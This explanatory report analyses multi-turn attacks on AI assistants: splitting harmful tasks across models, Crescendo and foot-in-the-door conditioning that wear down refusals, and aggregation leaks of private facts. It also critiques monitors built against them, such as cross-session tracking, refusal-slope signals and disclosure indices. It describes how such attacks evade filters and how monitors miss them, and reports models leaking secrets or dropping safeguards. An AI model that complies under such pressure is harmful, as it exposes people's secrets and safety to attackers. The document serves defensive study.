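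Mistral 7B was tested both here and in the study with three roles, with very different results. Jones and colleagues recorded a success rate of 17.0% when it worked alone on a divided coding task, lower than its 24.3% on the undivided task. Srivastav and Zhang recorded 94.6%. The two studies used different tasks and different standards for success. Jones and colleagues required working code with the right flaw in it, while Srivastav and Zhang required a reply that stayed on the subject.

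The frontier model's provider sees only ordinary programming questions and good answers in its logs, because the harmful half of the work happens on a computer it doesn't control. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to harm in this way, and that developers should test their models in combination with others. They should also repeat the tests after release, since any new model, whoever makes it, creates new combinations.

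### Testing on questions that models refuse

A fair test of fragmentation needs questions that the strong model refuses and the weak model can't answer. If either condition fails, the attacker has no reason to split the task. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing test sets often fall short. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in a leading test set on hazardous knowledge.

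They therefore had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 new questions and kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused to answer it, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The table gives the percentage of the biology questions that an attacker answered correctly with the help of each model. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question.

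| Model that the attacker questioned | Direct request | Crescendo | Best single-prompt jailbreak | Splitting the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
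| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 81.2 |

Splitting has its biggest advantage on GPT-5, which refused almost everything else. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better. Brown and colleagues' figures show their method tied with a single-prompt jailbreak on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though they claim theirs did best. The test has only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points and small gaps mean little. The answer key also comes from a consensus among models, not from biologists.

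Even so, the pattern makes sense, because better refusals make jailbreaks harder, while splitting a task into harmless-looking parts still works. A defender who tested only single-prompt jailbreaks and Crescendo would have thought GPT-5 much safer than it was.

Even with splitting, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%. The parts of a dangerous question are often still close enough to its subject that a cautious model refuses them, and those refusals leave a record in the logs. Splitting also gave worse results than asking directly when the strong model would answer the original question.

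The individual parts are hard for a filter to recognise. Brown and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After training on examples of these exact attacks, which a defender couldn't normally expect to have, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

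Tests for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools, have been slower to cover fragmentation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced the DecompBench benchmark in 2026 because existing benchmarks didn't explicitly include harmful tasks split into harmless steps.

### Linking sessions, accounts and models

If the marketing employee spreads her four questions over several sessions, the firm has to link the sessions to find her. Li and colleagues reach this conclusion by analysis, since their experiments cover only attacks within a single conversation. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that tracks users across sessions.

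The starting point was a monitor that reads a user's most recent prompts, up to about a hundred. It worked when a large share of those prompts were harmful, but if an attacker also uses the service for ordinary things, the newer prompts displace the harmful ones. The improved version scores every prompt as it arrives and keeps the 30 most suspicious, however old they are. A model then reads those 30 together, and if it judges the user dangerous, the service stops answering that user.

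With the general-purpose model Llama 3 70B as the reader, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a reader that can reason about a list of prompts. Large amounts of harmless use still raised the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags.

The harmless users in this test were also artificial. Their prompts were pieces of hazardous-sounding questions that models are willing to answer. This makes them hard to tell apart from the attackers, but the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag someone who mostly asks about everyday topics as an attacker.

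All of this assumes that the provider can trace the prompts to one stable account, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may use several. The sauce firm's staff log in under their own names, which helps, but two colleagues who each ask two of the four questions would still look like two people doing their jobs. Linking accounts is harder for the provider of a public chatbot, which would need identity checks, payment details or device records, or would have to compare what different customers write. If the attacker takes half of the questions to a competitor, neither company has the full record, and they could assemble it only by sharing customers' conversations.

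The harm to privacy begins well before that. A filter that checks one reply can discard it afterwards, whereas a monitor that links sessions has to keep some data on everybody. Employees ask a staff assistant about sick pay, grievances and notice periods. A list of the 30 most suspicious things an innocent employee has typed is likely to include the most awkward ones, filed under that employee's name, and the firm would have to keep this new record secret.

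False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. Suppose the firm has 2,000 staff, one of whom is collecting the recipe, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. The security team must then read about 20 innocent people's conversations to find one thief, and the monitor may not have flagged the thief at all. If nobody is after the recipe this year, the team reads only innocent people's conversations.

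The firm can reduce the intrusion by linking only the questions that touch on the recipe, storing a short label such as "asked about kettle temperature" instead of the text, and deleting the labels after a few weeks. Each measure also helps a patient attacker. For example, a record that lasts a month can't connect questions asked three months apart. This limited record is probably justified for one valuable recipe and a narrow set of topics, but a permanent file on everything that every employee asks is much harder to defend.

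Another approach is to look for patterns across many users without tracking individuals. Clio, a system from Anthropic, groups millions of conversation snippets by subject and can reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues note that its developers published no figures on how well it detects such abuse. Clio also may not find a single employee who asks four questions.

### Cases outside the laboratory

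OpenAI reported in February 2025 that people had used its models to apply for jobs under false identities. According to Brown and colleagues, the applicants had help at each step of recruitment, including cover letters and answers to interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, and no reply had to mention the false identities that made the applications fraudulent. A monitor that read all of one applicant's sessions might still see only an ordinary job-seeker, so the evidence had to come from many users' activity.

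Anthropic's November 2025 report describes an espionage campaign by a group the company calls GTG-1002. The report's title calls the campaign the first reported case of cyber espionage orchestrated by AI. The operators gave the model their tasks in small pieces, and Brown and colleagues cite the report as an example of the strategy they set out to test. This approach suits computer security because a network's owner and an intruder may both want to know whether a server has a weakness, and it is impossible to tell from the question alone which of them is asking.

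Brown and colleagues open their paper with an attack in Las Vegas in January 2025, when a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a hotel. One person died and seven were injured. The man had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. According to press reports, he asked it about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

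This case fits the pattern less well than the paper suggests. The account doesn't show that he was trying to avoid a refusal, and he may just have asked what he wanted to know. Deliberate splitting and ordinary planning can look the same in the logs. The harm can be just as serious either way, so a monitor shouldn't depend on proof of intent to deceive.

### What the model added

If the attacker in the Las Vegas case could have found the same information elsewhere, for example by looking up fireworks law, the model may not have made any difference. Testing this requires comparing what the attacker achieved with the model to what the same attacker could have achieved without it.

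Brown and colleagues measure this as *misuse uplift*, which is the success rate of an attack on a set of tasks minus the success rate of a weak, unrestricted model working alone. For a single question, the leakage formula similarly compares the adversary's belief before and after.

The measured benefit of splitting depends heavily on the baseline. With GPT-5, splitting raised the score on the biology questions from 1.3% to 50.6%, an apparent gain of about 49 points. But the direct score was low because GPT-5 refused, and an attacker who meets a refusal can still guess. Brown and colleagues report that the weak model did about as well as guessing. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%, so GPT-5 added roughly 25 points. The baseline was also low by design, because the researchers had removed the questions that weak models could answer.

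A weak model also differs from a person with a search engine, and Brown and colleagues call it a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert. They found that internet searches and unrestricted open models were enough to solve most existing safety tests, so this is a good objection to much of the older evidence. A high success rate on such a test shows that a model broke its rules, but it doesn't show that anyone became more dangerous.

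Uplift can also fall because open models improve. The attacker can then do more without the frontier model, so the subtraction gives a smaller number even though the attacker has become more capable. Jones and colleagues expect attacks that combine models to succeed more often as both the strong and the weak model improve. The total success rate can rise while the provider's share of it falls, so a provider should look at both.

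The other reply to the objection is that someone still has to know which parts matter, notice what is missing and put the parts in the right order. The coding experiment gives some idea of how hard the last step can be. With Claude 3 Opus doing the difficult part, Llama 2 70B finished the job 42.7% of the time, while the smaller Llama 2 13B finished it only 4.0% of the time. An attacker who has the facts but can't combine them gets real help from a model that can, even if every fact is on a public website.

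This reply is weaker when the attacker plans the task and combines the parts alone. The model has then supplied only the parts, and its contribution depends on how hard they were to get. Sometimes the difficulty is time. Brown and colleagues describe an attacker who has an unrestricted copy of the same model but can run it at only a hundredth of the speed. The provider's service adds no knowledge in that case, but it cuts months of work to days.

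The sauce firm can ask the same questions about the marketing employee. General advice on cooking tomatoes is in any cookbook, so those answers added almost nothing. The batch weights and kettle settings are not public, so the firm should check whether she could have found them without the assistant. If both were in a shared folder she could already open, the assistant only saved her time, and the firm should fix the folder first. If they were in separate systems that only storeroom staff and engineers can use, the assistant gave her access that her job didn't give her, and the firm should limit what it can look up for her.

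## Behavioural conditioning: a model that refuses less as the conversation goes on

In a fragmentation attack, the assistant can follow its rules in every reply and still give the sauce recipe away. In behavioural conditioning, it breaks a rule because of what came earlier in the session. The assistant gave the driver the whole recipe when he asked his last question, but refused the same question in every new session, where only the preceding text was different.

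### The same request with and without its history

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) ran a fresh-session check on seven models. They had GPT-5 write 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 leading up to a request for help with a crime and 500 to a request for offensive content. They sent each model the full conversations and, separately, each last message alone in a new session. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage of last requests that succeeded.

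| Model | Crime, with history | Crime, alone | Offensive content, with history | Offensive content, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5 | 0.7 | 97.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 27.4 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | 43.9 | 28.9 | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1 | 11.6 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4 | 11.8 | 80.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

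On GPT-4o Mini, the requests for help with a crime almost never succeeded alone, so the conversation history accounts for nearly all of the 33.5% success rate. On GPT-5, the success rate without any history was already about two thirds of the rate with it. The last message in these conversations contained a made-up reason for asking, so it could work as a single-prompt jailbreak. A tester who saw only the 43.9% would have blamed the conversation for many failures that would have happened without it.

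Conversation history sometimes made the models more careful. It lowered the success rate of requests for offensive content by 7.8 percentage points on GPT-4o and 10.6 on GPT-5 Mini. Earlier turns can make a request look innocent, but they also give the model more evidence of what the user is trying to get.

Kumarappan and Mujoo describe Gemini 2.5 Flash as nearly immune. That is fair for these conversations, but they fixed all five messages in advance, so the attack could not adapt to a refusal. Crescendo, which does adapt, worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Brown and colleagues' biology test. Although that test used a larger model and a different subject, its result is a reason not to treat a low score on one script as general resistance.

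As a defence, they also suggest having a safety system look at the last request without its history before the model answers. Going by their figures, this would help GPT-4o Mini much more than GPT-5, which often answers the request with or without the history.

### The foot in the door

The five-message scripts are modelled on the *foot-in-the-door* effect from social psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. In the first, a caller asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, the caller rang back and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards and listing the household products. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 52.8% agreed,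 compared with 22.2% of women who had received no earlier call.

In the second experiment, researchers asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. About 17% agreed when this was the first request. Among people who had accepted a small safe-driving sign two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Just under half agreed if they had earlier signed a petition to keep California beautiful, even though the petition had nothing to do with driving and a different person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that doing a small favour leads people to see themselves as someone who does this sort of thing.

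The comparison with a language model helps describe the pattern but explains little. The change in the householders still affected how they treated a stranger two weeks later. A model's change ends with the session unless the assistant keeps a memory, and a tester can undo it by deleting the earlier turns. The pattern doesn't require the model to have a self-image. The model may have learned it from human writing, where people who have agreed to something often go on agreeing, but the experiments described here don't test that.

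Freedman and Fraser also compared one small request with none. Their results therefore can't answer the main question about escalating attacks, which is whether a series of growing requests works better than the same number of small ones.

### How earlier replies shape the next one

A more direct explanation starts from how a model writes a reply. Li and colleagues express it as follows:

rₜ ~ V( · | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁ )

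Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}

qₜ is the user's message at turn t, rₜ is the reply and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation before that turn. V is the model, which gives each possible reply a probability that depends on the message and the history. The second line adds the new message and reply to the history, so a small concession at one turn can make a larger one more likely later.

This can happen in at least two ways. The earlier turns can change what a request seems to mean, so that a question about quantities looks like the next step in an ordinary task. They can also set a pattern, because in a text where an assistant has answered every question so far, the most likely continuation is another answer. After the driver's first few small successes, the conversation history contained an assistant discussing the recipe, and the model continued from there.

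Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking is good evidence for the second route, because the model wrote none of the compliant answers in the invented dialogue. Its resistance still fell as the number of invented exchanges grew, up to several hundred. The decline followed a power law, in which each doubling of the number of exchanges has about the same proportional effect. Models learning harmless tasks from examples in a prompt produced the same kind of curve. This suggests that the attack uses *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. That ability is also one of the most useful things about these models, and it would be hard to stop the attack without damaging that ability.

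Crescendo builds its compliant history from the model's own replies. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) note in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that it also removes refused turns from the conversation the model sees, so the model continues from a record of its own cooperation with no refusals in it. To an investigator, the conversation as the model last saw it may make the model look more compliant than it was. The service's full logs may still contain the missing refusals.

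Later attacks developed the same idea. Weng, Jin and colleagues automated a version in 2025 and named it Foot-in-the-Door, and Echo Chamber followed in 2026. Li and colleagues group both with Crescendo as attacks that first get the model to agree to harmless or loosely related requests. They also point out that more carefully organised attacks tend to produce longer conversations, and that earlier studies had rarely checked whether the organisation or the length makes the model give in.

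### Escalation against mere length

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing direct requests, reworded repetition and gradual escalation. They used 100 harmful goals and allowed up to ten turns each for repetition and escalation. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and an attempt counted as successful if any reply scored at least 4. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

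| Model | One direct request | Persistent repetition | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

The last two columns differ by 35 to 59 percentage points, far too much to come from chance or extra attempts alone.

The experiment compares two opposite kinds of history. An attacker who repeats a refused request builds up a history of refusals, while one who starts with safe topics builds up a history of answers. If a model tends to continue the pattern in front of it, a history of refusals should make it refuse again. The result fits the account in which a model follows its own earlier behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the requests have to grow more harmful along the way for the attack to work.

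A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, comes closer to answering this. They gave seven open models a series of preparatory questions followed by one of 50 harmful requests. Every version of the series had the same number of questions. In one, the questions became steadily more harmful, in another the researchers reused mild ones throughout, and in a third the harm levels came in random order.

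On both Vicuna models, repeating mild questions worked exactly as well as escalating, with success rates of 96% on the smaller model and 100% on the larger. On Qwen2, the gap was two requests out of 50. Escalation was clearly more successful on Llama-3 (82%, compared with 46% for mild repetition) and Gemma 2 (72%, compared with 48%). Random order tied with escalation on Mistral, at 100%.

The text of the paper describes escalation as the strongest method on every model, which these ties contradict. The formal finding is more careful, claiming only that the results are consistent with a contribution from how the attacker organises the conversation, beyond the amount of text. The experiments can support about that much. For some models, a record of answering mild questions was enough by itself, while for others the rising order added a lot.

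The random order succeeded only 24% and 28% of the time on the Vicuna models, possibly because a very harmful question early on drew a refusal that then stayed in the conversation history. This is a guess, since the researchers don't report the replies to the preparatory questions, but it would fit the other results.

The ties matter more to a defender than the wins, because a monitor that looks for steadily more harmful messages would have missed the mild repetition, in which the messages did not become more harmful until the last request.

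These are all older models. The ordering test used small open models from 2023 and 2024, and even the strongest models in the first experiment are now well behind the best available. Li and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, only in a separate experiment, where an attacking model that revised its plan after each reply achieved 47% of the goals. They didn't test direct requests in that experiment, so we can't tell how much of the 47% was due to the conversation history.

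### What changes inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request after a long conversation might no longer recognise that the request is harmful, or it might recognise this and answer anyway. The two possibilities call for different defences, because in the second case a monitor with access to the model's internal activity could still detect that recognition.

While a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers can average the hidden states for a set of harmful requests, do the same for matching harmless ones, and subtract:

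v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result is a direction, v, and the further a new hidden state lies along it, the more that state resembles the harmful examples. In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested single prompts and found that harmfulness and refusal have different directions. A model can therefore comply with a request it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless.

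In September 2026, Husieva and Alvarez tracked these directions through whole conversations. They used three open models of seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2) and three automated attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming). They calculated the directions from 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless goals, then tested them on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals about other subjects.

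Harmful conversations became easier to tell apart from harmless ones as they went on, especially in the middle and later layers of the models. The separation was best when the model had the full conversation, and generally got worse when the researchers removed the history or put the same conversation into a single message. Directions learned from single prompts were also less reliable than those learned from conversations, which may be one reason detectors built for single prompts do worse on long attacks.

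Husieva and Alvarez calculated a second direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and found that it was only weakly related to the harmfulness direction. They conclude that the attacks don't work by preventing the model from detecting the harm. On this reading, a conditioned model still represents the conversation as harmful, but that representation has less influence on whether it refuses.

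The evidence for that reading is suggestive at best. The study is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and they didn't change the internal activity to see whether the model would start refusing again. Their second direction is only a stand-in for refusal, because an attack can fail for other reasons, such as when the model gives a useless answer. They also mention a simpler explanation for the growing separation, which is that the later messages in an attack are more openly harmful and so should be easier to recognise.

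An earlier study seems to conflict with this result. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* found that as a Crescendo attack went on, Llama-3-8B's representation of its own final reply moved towards the harmless region. The study used five hand-made attacks on one model. Both results can be right, because the earlier study examined the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message. A model could represent the request as part of a harmful conversation and still represent its own answer as acceptable.

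The directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were fairly similar, while X-Teaming's had little in common with either. A detector trained on one kind of attack would detect some of the others, but a firm would have to test it on each.

### Long conversations without an attacker

Models can also get worse in long conversations when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving a model complete instructions in one message with giving it the same information bit by bit. Across 15 models, six kinds of ordinary task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces. Most of the loss disappeared when all the pieces were put into one message, so it was caused mainly by spreading the information over several turns, not by the wording of the pieces.

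The study shows that models handle information less reliably when it arrives over many turns. It is reasonable to worry that they also apply safety rules less reliably, but the study didn't test this because it measured the quality of the work, not refusals.

In August 2025, OpenAI said in a statement called *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time it could give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI published no figures on how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did. The admission still deserves some weight, because a company has little reason to exaggerate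 a fault of this kind in its own product.

A person in that position isn't attacking anything, so a defence that depends on recognising bad intentions wouldn't protect them. The same is true at the sauce firm, with much less at stake. Suppose an employee spends an hour with the staff assistant on a complicated rota, and the assistant eventually mentions who is on medical leave, which it would have refused to do at the start. The fresh-session check would show that the history changed the answer, but the security team should not treat this as proof that the employee wanted it to happen.

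### The slope of refusals as a warning signal

If a model refuses less as a conversation goes on, a monitor could in principle watch the refusals and raise an alarm when they fall away. Mishra and colleagues propose a simple way to do this. For each reply, a classifier records c = 1 if the model refuses or hedges and c = 0 if it complies. (One sentence in the paper assigns the values the other way round, which would reverse the signal.) The monitor then fits a straight line through the recent values and changes the sign of its slope:

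S₃ = −slope = −Σ(i − ī)(cᵢ − c̄) / Σ(i − ī)²

Here i is the position of a reply in the window, and the bars mark averages. S₃ is positive when refusals are becoming rarer, zero when there is no trend, and negative when they are becoming more common. Because S₃ measures change, a model's overall refusal rate has little effect on it. The default window is six turns.

Suppose the assistant refuses the driver three times and then complies three times, so the six values are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The positions run from 1 to 6 and average 3.5. The fraction's numerator is −4.5 and its denominator is 17.5, so the signal is 4.5 / 17.5, or about 0.26.

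The next table shows how the signal would move if the assistant refused him for a long time and then complied with everything.

| Last six replies (1 = refusal) | Signal |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.14 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.23 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.26 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.23 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.14 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

No arrangement of six yes-or-no values gives more than 0.26. The published warning level for this signal is 0.35, so a full window can never trigger a warning. Read literally, the paper's formula covers seven values instead of six, which lowers the maximum to 0.21.

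The signal can exceed 0.35 only near the start of a session, while the window contains four replies or fewer. One refusal followed by one answer gives a signal of 1.0, so with these settings the monitor would raise an alarm about an employee who rephrases a badly worded question at the second turn. It would miss the driver when he gradually gets the assistant to refuse less over an afternoon.

Mishra and colleagues also convert the slope to a scale from 0 to 1 before combining it with other signals. A flat record becomes 0.5 on that scale, so a warning level of 0.35 would flag every conversation in which nothing had changed. They advise adjusting the warning levels for each deployment, and a firm that uses the raw slope with yes-or-no values would have to set its level below 0.26.

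The warning may also come late, depending on the warning level. As the table shows, the signal moves at the first changed reply and peaks at the third, so a warning level of 0.20 would raise the alarm at the second. Mishra and colleagues instead state that the delay is at least one full window after refusals start to decline, because the slope stays at zero until the monitor has that many new observations. With the default settings that would mean six turns or more, in a benchmark whose conversations have only eight, but the formula doesn't require this delay. A low warning level reacts quickly but also reacts to a single change of answer, so faster warnings come with more false alarms.

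The signal is back at zero by the bottom row of the table, even though the assistant now does whatever the driver asks. A monitor therefore has to keep a record of any earlier alarm. If it checks only the current value, the most thoroughly conditioned session will look as steady as a normal one.

All of this assumes that the classifier can recognise a refusal. The version that Mishra and colleagues tested looks for keywords, such as typical phrases of refusal and hedging. On 200 samples from their benchmark, its labels agreed with those of Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.00, where 1 would be perfect. They had wanted at least 0.7 before treating the two as interchangeable, and kept the keyword classifier only so that others could reproduce their results.

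Llama Guard judges whether a conversation is unsafe, not whether the model refused, so it is an imperfect check on the keywords. A kappa of zero with so little agreement would also result if one of the two gave every sample the same label. The audit therefore doesn't prove that the keywords miss refusals, but it gives no reason to trust them either. A firm would do better to have people label a few hundred of its own assistant's replies as refusals or answers, and check the classifier against those.

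The benchmark results don't settle how useful the refusal signal is. In the first version of CRA-Bench, a weighted sum of three signals separated every conditioning attack from the benign twins, but it worked just as well without the refusal signal. In the later version, with five attack types and more varied wording, the best weights that Mishra and colleagues found put 95% on the refusal signal. That combination had an AUROC of 0.784 across all five, which is well above chance but would still mean many mistakes.

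An attacker who uses Crescendo carefully may never trigger a refusal, or may remove any that occur, which leaves the signal's values at zero throughout. The slope is better suited to detecting attackers like the driver, who ask openly and keep pushing. To catch refusals that the attacker has removed, the monitor has to read the service's own log of every reply, including those the user later deleted or regenerated.

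The signal also doesn't distinguish persuasion from explanation. If an employee gets an answer about ingredients once she mentions a customer's nut allergy, her record could look exactly like the driver's. Someone reading the two conversations would quickly see that she gave the assistant a good reason to answer, while he just kept pressing until it did.

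## Aggregation leakage: harmless facts that together reveal a secret

Someone who wants to find out which colleague in accounts is ill doesn't have to wear down the assistant's refusals, as the driver did to get the recipe. The assistant gives any employee the same answers about the staff list, the rota and the holiday calendar in any session. People who guard databases and official secrets faced this kind of leak long before language models existed, and their partial solutions help explain what can work in a conversation.

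### Permitted questions with a forbidden answer

A road closure, a hotel booking for engineers and a warning to fishing boats may all be public, yet together reveal the date of a missile test. American secrecy rules therefore let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if it shows a connection that the separate items don't. This power is hard to limit because almost any fact could belong to some revealing collection, so an official who applied the idea strictly could withhold nearly everything.

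Databases have a more exact version, the *inference problem*. Users may ask for totals and averages but not for one person's record, and the obvious safeguard is to reject queries about small groups. Suppose the sauce firm's payroll database gives totals only for groups of at least four. Accounts has four men and one woman. An employee asks for the total sick days in accounts and gets 31, then asks for the men's total and gets 9. The woman therefore took 22 days, though the database would have rejected a query about her alone.

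Database researchers call the second question a *tracker*, because subtracting its answer from a wider total isolates one person. The database could also check each question against earlier ones and refuse any that would isolate someone, but two employees could still ask one question each and combine the answers.

### Naming a person from a few attributes

Deleting the names from a table doesn't protect people if the other columns can still identify them. In 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous data. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, she needed only his date of birth, gender and ZIP code, all of which also appeared in a voter list.

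Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, counts the possible combinations of gender, ZIP code and birth date to explain why this works. The voter list covered two genders, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years, which makes 365,000 combinations for only 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly at random, about 86% of them would have a unique combination. Real voters cluster in fewer birth years, so the true share is lower, but these three ordinary facts together can still identify many voters.

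Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that 87% of people in the United States were probably unique by ZIP code, gender and date of birth, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle repeated the calculation with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Researchers still quote the 87% figure without this correction.

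To name someone, an attacker also needs a list that pairs names with the same attributes. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes a test on volunteers in a public genome project, about 579 of whom had given all three details. Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42%. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that such results don't discredit the removal of identifying details as a whole. The drop from 53% to 18% when a county replaces a town partly supports that argument, because vaguer data protects many more people.

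Sweeney's own remedy, *k-anonymity*, relies on making data vaguer. A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same identifying attributes as at least k − 1 other rows. Suppose the firm publishes this list of absences:

| Department | Age | Age after grouping | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 34 | 30–39 | Medical |
| Accounts | 38 | 30–39 | Holiday |
| Warehouse | 51 | 50–59 | Medical |
| Warehouse | 57 | 50–59 | Medical |

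With exact ages, anyone who knows the 34-year-old in accounts can find that person's reason in the table. With age groups, every row matches one other and the table is 2-anonymous. This makes the two accounts staff harder to tell apart, but it doesn't protect the two warehouse workers because both their rows give the same reason. The guarantee also covers only one table, so a second table that groups the same people differently may separate them again.

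### How a conversation repeats the problem

The leak about the employee on medical leave is a tracker attack in ordinary language. The staff list has five people and the rota has four, so subtracting one from the other leaves a single person. A rule that refuses questions about fewer than four people would still allow questions about either group.

The conclusion could be wrong, since the absent colleague might be on jury service or a training course. But a false rumour about somebody's health can also do harm.

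Aggregation leakage reveals a fact about a person or an asset, while fragmentation produces instructions. This changes what a defender can look for. A firm with a secret recipe has a copy of it and can search the replies for pieces of it. The firm has no similar text to search for when the secret is that an employee is on medical leave, because the main clue is the employee's absence from the rota.

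### Scoring what the assistant has disclosed

Mishra and colleagues propose a way to measure this build-up. Their monitor extracts the people, organisations and places in each reply and records which attributes the assistant has disclosed about them. Their example list for a person has six attributes: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Each attribute has a weight of 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The accumulation index is then:

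S₂ = Σ(w × a²) / Σ(w_max)

For each person, w is the total weight of the attributes disclosed so far, a is the share of the list disclosed, and w_max is the weight of the complete list. The sums cover everyone in the conversation. Squaring a keeps the score low while the assistant has disclosed only a few facts and raises it quickly as a profile nears completion.

Suppose the firm classifies name and employer as public, role as internal, location and schedule as confidential, and contact details as restricted. The complete list then has a weight of 0.95. For one person, the index rises as follows.

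| Newly disclosed | Its weight | Total weight, w | Share disclosed, a | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1/6 | 0.00 |
| Employer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2/6 | 0.01 |
| Role | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3/6 | 0.05 |
| Location | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4/6 | 0.19 |
| Schedule | 0.20 | 0.60 | 5/6 | 0.44 |
| Contact details | 0.35 | 0.95 | 6/6 | 1.00 |

The fourth value, for example, is 0.40 × (4/6)² / 0.95, or 0.19. The default warning level is 0.20, so the monitor warns only at the fifth attribute. No three attributes can trigger a warning, because even the three most sensitive score slightly less than 0.20. Contact details alone score 0.01, although they are in the most sensitive tier, so a turn-level filter would still have to catch somebody's home number.

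### What the index misses

The session that exposed the employee on medical leave would probably never trigger a warning. Suppose that after the first answer the monitor records a name, an employer and a role for all five people in accounts. The index is then 0.05. The rota adds a schedule for four of them, which raises the index to 0.16. If the monitor also counts "no holiday booked" as schedule information about the fifth person, the index ends at 0.19.

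After the rota, the person on leave has the lowest individual score, because the index measures how much the assistant has revealed about someone and it has revealed the least about that person. The attacker's inference depends on that missing information. The list of attributes also leaves out health. The firm could add "absent for medical reasons", but the extractor would then have to work out who is absent and why from three ordinary answers, which is the same reasoning the attacker does.

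The index also counts only what the assistant discloses, not what the user already knows. A colleague may know someone's name, employer, role and desk before opening the chat. If the assistant then supplies only that person's schedule, the index is below 0.01, even though the colleague now has five of the six attributes.

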